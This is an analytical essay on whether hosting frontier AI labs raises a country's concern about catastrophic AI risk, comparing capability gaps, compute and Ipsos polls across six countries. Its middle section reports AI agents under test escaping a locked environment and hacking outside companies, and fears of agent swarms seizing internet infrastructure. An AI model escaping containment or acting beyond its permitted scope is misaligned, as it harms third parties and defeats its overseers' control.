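# Does hosting frontier AI labs make a country worry more about catastrophic AI risk?

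## What does the claim say, and which countries are close to the frontier?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. People could cause such a catastrophe by misusing an AI system, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a country's power and water networks. An AI system could also cause one by acting against human intentions in a way that people cannot stop or correct, which specialists call loss of control. Researchers disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are.

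Catastrophic AI risk entered ordinary politics in 2023. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that build the most capable systems, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government brought delegates from 28 countries to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Three years later, Americans are arguing over whether to slow AI development down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of their Chinese rivals.

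Japan, South Korea and India have strong engineers and large technology firms, but by most accounts their public debates about AI focus much less on catastrophic risk and more on growth, jobs, deepfakes and the fear of falling behind. Some observers attribute this to the countries' distance from the technology.

The proximity claim is that the closer a country is to frontier model development, the more concern it shows about catastrophic AI risk. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that builds such models. A host country is one where a frontier lab has its headquarters or main research site. The countries usually listed as hosts are the United States, Britain and China. A comparison country is technically capable but has no leading frontier lab. Japan, South Korea and India are the natural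 choices.

In its loosest form, the claim is that host countries worry and others don't. Under the definition above, concern should also rise with closeness to the frontier, so a country halfway there should be moderately concerned, and concern should grow within a country as its companies catch up. These predictions make the claim easier to test and disprove. Most people who make the claim also mean it causally. They think the labs' presence produces the worry, through jobs, news coverage or a sense of responsibility. Even if concern rose neatly with closeness across countries, that would not be enough to prove the labs caused it.

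### Whose concern, and concern about what

Anyone testing the claim has to decide whose worry to count. The public, AI researchers and the government in one country can differ sharply in how much they worry, and being close to the frontier may affect each group differently.

The evidence on public worry comes from surveys, but many of them measure something other than worry about catastrophic risk. A question such as "does AI make you nervous?" picks up general unease, which is worry about AI in daily life, such as its effects on jobs, privacy and misinformation. Someone can be very nervous about losing a job to software without ever having thought about extinction. A country could therefore rank near the top for nervousness and near the bottom for worry about catastrophic risk, and only a question about catastrophe would reveal the difference.

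Researchers know the technology better, but they are hard to assign to countries. Many trained abroad, and some who live in Bengaluru or Tokyo work for American companies. Grouping the same researchers by workplace rather than nationality could change a country's survey results.

The test for governments relies on their documents and has four parts: whether the government names catastrophic AI risk, imposes binding duties on the most capable models, funds a body that tests for such hazards, and accepts limits on development or release. Law and funding count for more than wording, because officials choose words for many reasons. All six governments signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, which spoke of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models, but a government could have signed out of politeness rather than worry.

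The names of government AI institutes are also a misleading measure of a country's concern about AI risk. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and a few months later the Trump administration turned the American equivalent into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ranking countries in mid-2025 by whether their institutes had "safety" in the name would have put Japan, which had opened an AI Safety Institute the year before, ahead of both Britain and the United States. But the two renamed bodies kept testing models for dangerous abilities. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they jointly evaluated the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

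### Headquarters and model counts

The simplest measure of a country's closeness to the frontier is whether leading labs are based there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American. China has Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and many smaller labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Britain has Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London and which Google bought in 2014. France has Mistral AI, and South Korea has LG AI Research. Japan and India have companies that train their own language models, but none that competes for the lead.

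Counting models depends less on reputation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of "notable" models, which it picks by hand for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a February 2026 snapshot of that database to count the notable models of 2025 by country. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, four of them from LG AI Research. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The chart covers only a selection of places and leaves out Japan and India, which may have had some, but the places shown account for nearly all of the year's 95 or so models.

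It looks odd that Britain, the home of Google DeepMind, has only one model, but the counting rule explains part of this. Stanford HAI assigns models to countries by their authors' workplaces, so a single author at a British institution is enough to make a model count for Britain. Its tally by organisation includes DeepMind's work under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025. Almost all of those 12 evidently count as American only.

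Epoch AI has changed how it classifies Google DeepMind by country. Its table of models up to December 2025 listed the lab's systems as both American and British, while its table from about half a year later lists the lab as American. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from June 2025, appears in both tables but has the British label only in the earlier one. If all 12 of Google's models had kept both labels, Britain would rank third in the world, well ahead of South Korea, instead of level with Canada.

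### How far behind is China?

Counts don't measure quality, and the definition of a frontier model depends on quality. The gap in quality is usually expressed as a lag in months, the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today.

Epoch AI has measured how far China trails the frontier using its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Every model at the frontier over the period came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap was never shorter than four months. It was widest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023.

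The estimate stops in December 2025. For 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models is a close substitute, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. The average gap in score was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later with a score of 158.2.

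The four-month figure uses a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the runs. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI gives two reasons to think the real lag is even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the closed labs do not always release their best systems.

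Government testers at AISI have measured the gap in one field, offensive cyber work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese models with older American ones on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks where a full attack takes dozens of steps. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

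AISI warns against generalizing this result to other capabilities. It also notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. However, the newest American models had just made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and nobody knows whether open models will make similar ones.

The measured gap depends on the test, even for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched an American model released five months earlier on AISI's short cyber tasks, but CAISI tested it on a broader suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Kimi K3 later scored higher than any previous open-weight model, including GLM-5.2, in the joint British and American evaluation, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's cyber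 ability has a wide confidence interval because it comes from one benchmark with 41 tasks.

Some widely reported figures make the gap between US and Chinese models look far smaller. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* puts the lead of Anthropic's top model over the best Chinese model at 2.7% in March 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that top Chinese models were 3% behind in early October, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The 3% is a gap in test scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A small difference in score among the leaders can stand for many months of development, so these percentages are compatible with the estimates in months. Only three of the top 15 models on the LiveBench leaderboard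 were Chinese.

Sources disagree on whether the gap is closing. AISI and Bloomberg Intelligence found that it was, but Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models rose slightly, from an average of three months in the period before October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, and blamed export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

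China has been behind the United States throughout, by something like four to eight months on most tests. Whether it counts as a frontier host depends on how strictly "near" is read. On a strict reading, only the United States qualifies. A looser reading that includes China seems better for this purpose, because the hazards that testers worry about can arise in models that are not the most capable, and because no other country comes close. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 146.8 for OpenAI's o3 and about 139 for the best Chinese models at the time.

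A country's perceived distance from the frontier can also differ from its measured distance. Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models trailing, yet people in Washington still talk as though China were about to catch up. If concern depends on closeness to the frontier, it may well depend on perceived closeness, which benchmarks don't measure.

### Computers, chips and branch offices

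Frontier training needs enormous clusters of specialised chips, so another measure of closeness to the frontier is how much of this computing power a country has. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France played marginal roles. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes Britain's role as marginal too.

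Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity in early 2025. Epoch AI describes the coverage as uneven across companies and sectors, but believes the overall distribution is broadly representative. It also rounds the specifications of Chinese systems. A cluster's location does not show who uses it, since a lab in London can rent machines in Iowa. Poleg avoids this problem by adding up the estimated computing power behind notable models and splitting it among the countries of their developers. The United States and China still account for nearly all of it.

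A country's total number of data centres is a poor measure of how close it is to the AI frontier. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 523 in Britain, 449 in China, 337 in Canada, 322 in France, 222 in Japan and 153 in India, but cautions that these counts don't reflect size or computing power. Britain has more data centres than China on this list, although China is clearly closer to the frontier.

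Ranking countries by their role in the chip supply chain gives yet another order. Two of the three leading makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. By this measure, Taiwan is as close to the frontier as anywhere, and South Korea is not far behind. A country can be essential to frontier AI in this way without ever training a frontier model.

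Foreign labs have also opened offices in Asia. OpenAI opened one in Tokyo in 2024 and one in Seoul in 2025. Anthropic opened one in Tokyo in 2025 and announced another in Bengaluru. These branches bring customers, partners and some staff into contact with a frontier company, but the main research sites and the decisions about training remain elsewhere. Having a branch is of little use as a measure of closeness to the frontier, because all three comparison countries meet it.

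### Which countries change group

The table shows the main measures for the six countries, plus France and Canada. A dash means the source has no separate figure.

| Country | Home lab at or near the frontier | Notable models in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | Distance from the best model | Share of AI cluster performance, spring 2025 (Epoch AI) | Changes group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | 50 | Leads | About 75% | No |
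| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others | 30 | Roughly four to eight months | 15% | Only if "near" means level |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | 1 | None, if Google DeepMind counts as British | Marginal | Yes |
| South Korea | None; LG AI Research comes nearest | 5 | – | – | Yes |
| France | Mistral AI, some way behind | 1 | 12 index points in May 2025 | Marginal | Yes |
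| Canada | None | 1 | – | – | No |
| Japan | None | Not on the chart | – | Marginal | No |
| India | None | Not on the chart | – | – | No |

Whether Britain counts as a host country depends on the measure. It clearly does if we go by where researchers work. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and in Epoch AI's table from December 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 to GPT-5.2's 152.0, with overlapping margins of error, which put the lab at or very near the top of the world. Judged by ownership, notable models or computing clusters, Britain is a middling country with a famous subsidiary. The definition of a host country uses the main research site. This seems right for a claim about people and governments, since researchers in London live, vote and talk to ministers there, but the British result depends on it.

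South Korea is in the comparison group because it has no lab at the frontier, but it has five times as many notable models as Britain, France or Canada, and its memory chips go into the machines that train other countries' models. If concern rises with closeness to the frontier, South Korea should show more concern than Japan or India. France counts as a host only if the standard is having an independent lab that trains general-purpose models for the world market. South Korea also meets that standard, so using it would make the distinction between hosts and other countries much less meaningful.

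This matters because the comparison covers only six countries. The strongest result it can produce is for the three hosts to take the top three places. If hosting had nothing to do with concern, that would still happen by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three countries out of six. If one host swapped places with the comparison country just below it, the odds of a result at least that good would rise to one in ten. If Britain doesn't count as a host, the strongest result is for the United States and China to take the top two places, which would happen by luck one time in 15.

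Adding France and Canada to the comparison group strengthens the test slightly in theory, since there are 56 ways to choose three countries from eight. But this calculation overstates the evidence for the claim, because it treats countries as independent when their newspapers, researchers and officials often copy one another. The comparison also depends more on Britain than on any other country. Without it, the only hosts would be the two superpowers, and nobody could distinguish the effect of having frontier labs from the effect of being the United States or China.

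## Why might hosting frontier labs raise concern, or lower it?

A frontier lab could make its host country more worried about catastrophic AI risk because its staff see dangers early and tell others, it attracts critics, and the government gains the power to regulate it. It could also make the country less worried because it brings in money, a national race makes caution look like a disadvantage, and people may get used to a hazard they live with. These effects could occur together and cancel out, so labs might strongly affect a host country that looks no more worried than Japan.

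### What insiders see

Staff at a frontier lab work with a model before anyone outside can, so they learn early what it can do and how it goes wrong. They can then tell officials and journalists, most of whom live in the same country.

Events in the United States in 2026 fit this account. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a locked environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

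A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, according to the blogger Willison (2026).

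Some signatories explained where their worry came from. *Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's signatures and comments, includes a comment from Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic. He wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but said he had seen it put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety.

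Amodei (2026) went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems now help to build their successors, which specialists call recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

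Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak then to teach researchers much about the dangers. His concern grew as he watched the models improve, which we would expect if this explanation is right. However, this is one man's account, and he has a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anyone who shares Karpf's suspicion may take a lab's warning as marketing.

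Hugging Face detected the July attack and reported it to law enforcement before insiders at OpenAI connected it to their own tests, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Insiders' warnings also cross borders quickly. The Moroccan news site Le360 published *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) two days after the letter came out, and in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, The Indian Express reported who in Silicon Valley agreed with Amodei.

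If insiders' knowledge drives concern, researchers at the labs should worry most, followed by their governments, which hear from the labs privately. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Public concern should vary least between countries, because people read much the same news.

### Who gathers around a lab

People who fear AI have good reasons to be near the labs, where they can work on safety, watch the companies or lobby the officials who oversee them. Nolan sought outside views on the July letter from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog; the AI Policy Network; and Evitable, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher David Krueger. Insiders who quit join this community. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, left in September because he thought AI companies were putting competition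 before safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

Worry about AI also seems to affect where people choose to work. Of the 1,134 names on akrolsmir's list, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from everywhere else. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. If seeing powerful models were all that mattered, the shares at Anthropic and OpenAI should be close, because both companies were at the frontier. Anthropic may attract people who already worry, or its staff may find it easier to sign when their chief executive has signed.

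These percentages measure willingness to sign rather than worry. About 96% of staff at the three companies had not signed by that evening, but many may not have heard of the letter or may have feared their employer's reaction. Lab employees also sign letters on other issues. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand signed one against loosening limits on military AI.

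London has some of the same community. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that staff at Inherent Laboratories, a start-up there, signed the July letter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's essay. Le360 names ten firms whose staff signed, including France's Mistral but no Chinese, Japanese, South Korean or Indian lab. Their absence is weak evidence of how worried Asian researchers are, because few employees of a Chinese lab would have reason to petition Washington.

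Concern about AI risk may also lead people to found labs. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders have weighed AI's dangers since Anthropic began, so concern was part of why the lab exists. If so, attracting a lab would make a country more concerned only if concerned people came with it, and a branch office that mostly sells to customers would change little. Concern would be strong among researchers and activists but barely visible in national polls, because they are so few. Governments would respond to the extent that these people can reach them.

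### The power to regulate

A government that can give a lab orders has a reason to learn what the lab might do wrong, since voters will blame the government for a disaster it could have prevented. A government without a lab can regulate the sale and use of foreign models but has little say over how companies train them. The Trump administration took office promising to leave AI companies alone, but by May it was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

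This gives governments of host countries a motive that the public and researchers don't share, so the difference should show up mainly in laws, budgets and testing bodies. But a country without labs gives up less by demanding limits, because the limits would fall mostly on other countries' companies. Japan or India would therefore lose less than the United States by calling for strict international rules.

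### Jobs, revenue and lobbying

Labs and their suppliers bring jobs, tax revenue and rising share prices. Axios estimates that expectations about AI now support roughly 40% of the American stock market. A host government could lose some of these benefits if the companies did badly, so it has a reason to listen to them. In May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Donald Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute phone calls were enough to stop the order, even though it was entirely voluntary. Trump signed a narrower order in June, which does not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

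Lobbying can also raise concern. OpenAI helped to shape the wording of the July letter, and Altman has pressed officials on the need for pacing. The financial benefits extend beyond host countries. South Korea has no frontier lab, but its memory makers profit from the same boom, so if money dulls concern, it should do so there too. Where money does dull concern, we would expect governments to avoid binding duties, people whose incomes depend on AI to play down its dangers, and staff who own shares in their lab to be slower to speak out than academics.

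### The race

Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He cited the contest with China: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He had been more open to rules in July, after the Hugging Face attack, when he said his administration was "looking at controls" but that he did not want restrictions that would put America second to China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*).

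Officials in Beijing rejected Amodei's essay too. A foreign ministry spokesperson complained of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). They were reacting partly to its content, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. But the Global Times also warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. An official or newspaper can accept that the hazard exists and still treat a rival's call for caution as a trick.

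A country in a race has more to lose by acting on its concern, but it need not be less concerned. The July signatories give competitive pressure as one of their main reasons for worry. Researchers in racing countries may therefore be more alarmed, while their governments are less willing to accept limits. The four-part document test can detect concern without willingness to accept limits, because a government may name catastrophic risk and fund testing but refuse to slow anything down. Many members of the public may say both that AI is dangerous and that their country must win. If racing makes governments less willing to accept limits, the United States and China should resist them more than Britain, which has a frontier lab but isn't competing for first place. Countries trying to catch up may also resist limits.

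### Living near a hazard

People who live beside a hazard for years without an accident may stop noticing it. Researchers have studied this around nuclear power plants, with mixed results.

Researchers surveyed different samples of residents near the Tianwan nuclear plant in eastern China before and after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Perceived risk rose from "limited" to "great", and acceptance of nuclear power fell. Those living close to the plant were among the groups most sensitive to the accident, along with women and people on lower incomes.

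South Korean research found that residents' perception of risk differed greatly from one nuclear plant to another. It was highest near the Wolsong plant, probably because of an earlier problem there with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and lowest near the Hanbit plant. Residents who had worked in the nuclear field or had radiation safety training were less worried than their neighbours. *Trust perceptions among residents surrounding nuclear power plants*, a survey of five communities, found that trust varied a good deal between them. Most people were ambivalent about whether the plants were safe, and a significant minority strongly mistrusted them.

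Many people don't know that they live near a hazard. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Proximity (Mis)perception*, only 54% of American adults living within 25 miles of a nuclear site said they did. The figure was 30% for fracking wells and 24% for refineries. In the same study, people who saw more risk were less likely to report living nearby, while those who knew employees of the industry felt closer to the site, whatever the real distance.

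None of this shows that people get used to a hazard, because the calm neighbours may be the ones who chose to stay or who work at the plant. To show that people do, researchers would have to follow the same residents for years.

Like a nuclear plant, a frontier lab brings jobs, personal contact with staff and occasional incidents that can destroy trust. But radiation from a nuclear accident is usually worst near the plant, whereas an AI system that escaped human control could harm people in Osaka as easily as people in San Francisco. Most Americans also live far from any lab and, like people in Osaka, know AI as an app on their phone.

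The comparison therefore fits lab staff better than whole countries, and the evidence is mixed even for them. Nuclear workers have learned about a hazard that engineers know how to measure and contain, while the AI researchers who signed the July letter fear that nobody yet knows how to do the same for advanced AI. If familiarity calms people, long-serving staff should worry less than newcomers, officials who deal with labs every day should become less worried over time, and public concern in host countries should fade between incidents.

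### Which findings would separate these explanations?

A simple ranking of countries won't separate these explanations, because several would produce the same order. Timing and comparisons within a country are more informative.

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders see dangers first | Concern rises in the host country soon after a lab discloses a failure, and rises less elsewhere | The same disclosure raises concern just as much in Japan or India |
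| Worried people gather around labs | Lab staff were already worried when they joined, and safety groups are strongest where labs are | Most staff became worried only on the job, or countries without labs have equally strong safety groups |
| The power to regulate | Host governments fund testing and impose duties before their voters demand it | Governments without labs do as much, or push harder for international limits |
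| Jobs, revenue and lobbying | Concern is lowest where people earn most from AI, and rules weaken after companies object | Regions and countries that profit from AI worry as much as others |
| The national race | The United States and China name the hazard but refuse limits that Britain accepts | Either superpower accepts costly limits without waiting for the other |
| Familiarity | Worry falls with years spent near or inside a lab, and recovers after incidents | Long-serving staff worry as much as newcomers or more |

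## Do people in frontier countries worry more?

Most international polls on AI ask whether it makes people nervous or excited, so they measure general unease. Two polls by Ipsos, a market research company, come closer to measuring worry about catastrophic risk, because each includes a question about an AI system that people cannot control.

The first poll, by Ipsos, ran from 25 October to 8 November 2024 and asked 23,721 adults in 33 countries how likely various events were to happen in 2025. One was that a rogue AI program that nobody could shut down would cause significant havoc. Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024) found that 34% of respondents in the United States thought this likely, compared with 32% in China and 27% in Britain. In the comparison countries, the share was 21% in Japan, 35% in South Korea and 53% in India. The average for all 33 countries was 35%, and national shares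 ranged from 17% in Hungary to 64% in Malaysia.

The second question comes from a poll that Ipsos runs every year for the Halifax International Security Forum, a defence conference in Canada. Ipsos interviewed 23,586 adults in 30 countries in September and October 2025 (Bricker, 2025, *Ipsos World Affairs & Security Report 2025*). It asked how real they thought the threat was of an AI-based defence system breaking free of human control and endangering humanity. The share who called it very or somewhat real was 64% in the United States, 62% in Britain, 60% in South Korea, and 57% in both Japan and India. The poll did not include China.

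On the second question, the two hosts had higher figures than the three comparison countries, but not higher than Asia in general. The figure was 65% in Malaysia, 71% in Singapore, 72% in Thailand and 79% in Indonesia. The seven countries of South, Southeast and East Asia in the survey average 66%, three points more than the two hosts.

Ipsos added the defence system question to the Halifax poll in 2023, when the average was 60% and the United States was at 64% (Ipsos, *Attack of the drones*, 2023). The average was 62% in 2025. Ipsos (2026) reported 66% in the edition of 24 November 2026 and called this one of the fastest-growing fears in the research. That edition followed a summer of news about AI agents escaping from tests, which may account for part of the rise. If insiders' disclosures raise concern at home first, the rise should be steeper in the United States than in Japan or India,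 but the 66% is an average over 30 countries and doesn't show whether it was.

### Comparing the six countries

On the 2024 question, the three host countries average 31% and the three comparison countries 36%, the opposite of what the proximity claim predicts. If hosting a lab had no effect on people's answers, any three of the six countries could just as well have been the hosts. Of the 20 possible groups of three, 14 average at least 31%, so the real hosts' average is lower than that of a typical group.

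This result depends on India. Any three countries that include India average more than 31%, and half of the 20 possible groups of three include it. Without India, the hosts' 31% is higher than the 28% average of Japan and South Korea, but 4 of the 10 possible groups of three from the remaining five countries average at least as high.

Some of the Indian figure seems to have little to do with AI. In the same survey, 51% of Indian respondents thought an asteroid was likely to hit the Earth in 2025, and 53% thought aliens were likely to visit that year. The share who expected havoc from a rogue AI was also 53%. In Britain, 10% expected the asteroid and 7% the aliens. Respondents in some countries seem more willing than those in others to call any dramatic event likely.

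The asteroid question allows a crude correction for this, because the true risk is the same for everyone. Subtracting each country's asteroid share from its rogue AI share shows how much more likely its people think rogue AI is than an event with almost no chance of happening. The 2025 poll didn't ask about asteroids, but it asked about nine other threats: hacking, disinformation, a nuclear, biological or chemical attack, terrorism, a natural disaster, an epidemic, ethnic violence, armed conflict with another country, and danger to one's family. The average share who called these nine threats real roughly indicates how readily people in a country call any threat real. All figures in the table are percentages or differences in percentage points.

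| Country | Rogue AI likely (2024) | Asteroid likely (2024) | Difference | AI defence system a real threat (2025) | Average of nine other threats (2025) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 | 19 | 15 | 64 | 78 | −14 |
| Britain | 27 | 10 | 17 | 62 | 74 | −12 |
| China | 32 | 17 | 15 | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 35 | 16 | 19 | 60 | 61 | −1 |
| Japan | 21 | 9 | 12 | 57 | 70 | −13 |
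| India | 53 | 51 | 2 | 57 | 59 | −2 |

After the asteroid correction, the hosts average 15.7 points and the other three countries average 11. This is only weak support for the claim, because 5 of the 20 ways to pick three of the six countries give a lead at least that large. The result also depends on India again. Its score drops from 53 to 2 with the correction, so it now lowers the comparison group's average instead of raising it. Japan and South Korea alone average 15.5, almost the same as the hosts, and South Korea has the highest corrected score of the six.

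Other corrections give similar answers. Subtracting the share who expected aliens from the rogue AI share puts the hosts ahead by 17.3 percentage points to 11, and again 5 of the 20 picks match that. People in the host countries were on average 2.1 times as likely to expect the rogue AI as the asteroid, compared with 1.9 times in the comparison countries, and 7 of the 20 picks match that.

The claim is still poorly supported when more countries are included. In the 2024 poll of 33 countries, the 30 without a frontier lab have an average corrected score of 13.4, a little below the hosts' 15.7. But eight of them score higher than any host: France, Belgium, Germany, Italy, South Korea, Malaysia, Türkiye and Brazil. France and South Korea have labs that build their own general-purpose models, which might support the claim, but it is much harder to explain the scores of Belgium and Brazil by closeness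 to the frontier.

### The best result for the claim

The answers to the 2025 question seem to fit the proximity claim better. The United States and Britain take the top two places out of five, which would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two countries from five. South Korea comes third, as expected if concern rises with closeness to the frontier. The chance of this whole pattern arising by luck is one in 30.

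However, the order was quite different in 2024. Bricker reports how much each country's figure has changed since then, so the 2024 figures can be calculated to within about a point, allowing for rounding. India came first with 72%, followed by the United States with 60%, Japan with 58%, Britain with 55% and South Korea, which should have been third, with 54%. The comparison countries averaged 61% and the hosts 57.5%. Six of the 10 possible pairs of countries, including the hosts, averaged at least 57.5%.

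The hosts' lead in 2025 also disappears after correcting for people's general readiness to call threats real. Americans and Britons called almost all the threats real. In the United States, the AI defence system was the least feared of the ten threats, five points behind danger to one's family. In South Korea it ranked fifth, ahead of terrorism, epidemics and war. Measured against the other nine threats, the hosts average −13 and the comparison countries −5. Of the 10 possible ways to choose the host group from these countries, 9 give an average at least as high as that of the actual hosts.

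This correction is cruder than the asteroid one. Americans' high average worry about the nine other threats partly reflects real dangers at home, such as hurricanes and shootings, so subtracting it may understate how much they worry about AI. Still, the two corrections move the host countries in opposite directions, up in 2024 and down in 2025.

| Comparison | Hosts | Comparison countries | Picks that do at least as well as the hosts |
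|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI likely, 2024 | 31 | 36 | 14 of 20 |
| The same, without India | 31 | 28 | 4 of 10 |
| Rogue AI minus asteroid, 2024 | 15.7 | 11 | 5 of 20 |
| The same, without India | 15.7 | 15.5 | 5 of 10 |
| AI defence system a real threat, 2024 | 57.5 | 61 | 6 of 10 |
| AI defence system a real threat, 2025 | 63 | 58 | 1 of 10 |
| The same, minus nine other threats | −13 | −5 | 9 of 10 |

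Taken alone, the 2025 row would support the proximity claim and the last row would count against it. When results depend this much on the analyst's choices, the safest reading is that any effect of hosting labs on public worry is too small for these polls to detect.

The results also depend on which countries count as hosts. If Britain doesn't count because an American company owns its main lab, the United States is the only host in the 2025 poll. It ranks first of five countries, which would happen by chance one time in five. On the 2024 rogue AI question, the two remaining hosts would average 33% and the other four countries 34%.

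China's figure is also less reliable because it was 16 points higher in 2023. In the 2023 figures, host countries and comparison countries both average about 38%.

### Who answered

For the 2025 figures, Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people each in the United States and Britain, 2,000 in Japan, 500 in South Korea and 2,200 in India. It puts the margin of error at 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. The difference between an American and a South Korean figure therefore has a margin of about six points, so the Americans' four-point lead over South Korea could be sampling error. So could South Korea's three-point lead over Japan. The seven-point gap between the United States and Japan is large enough to be real.

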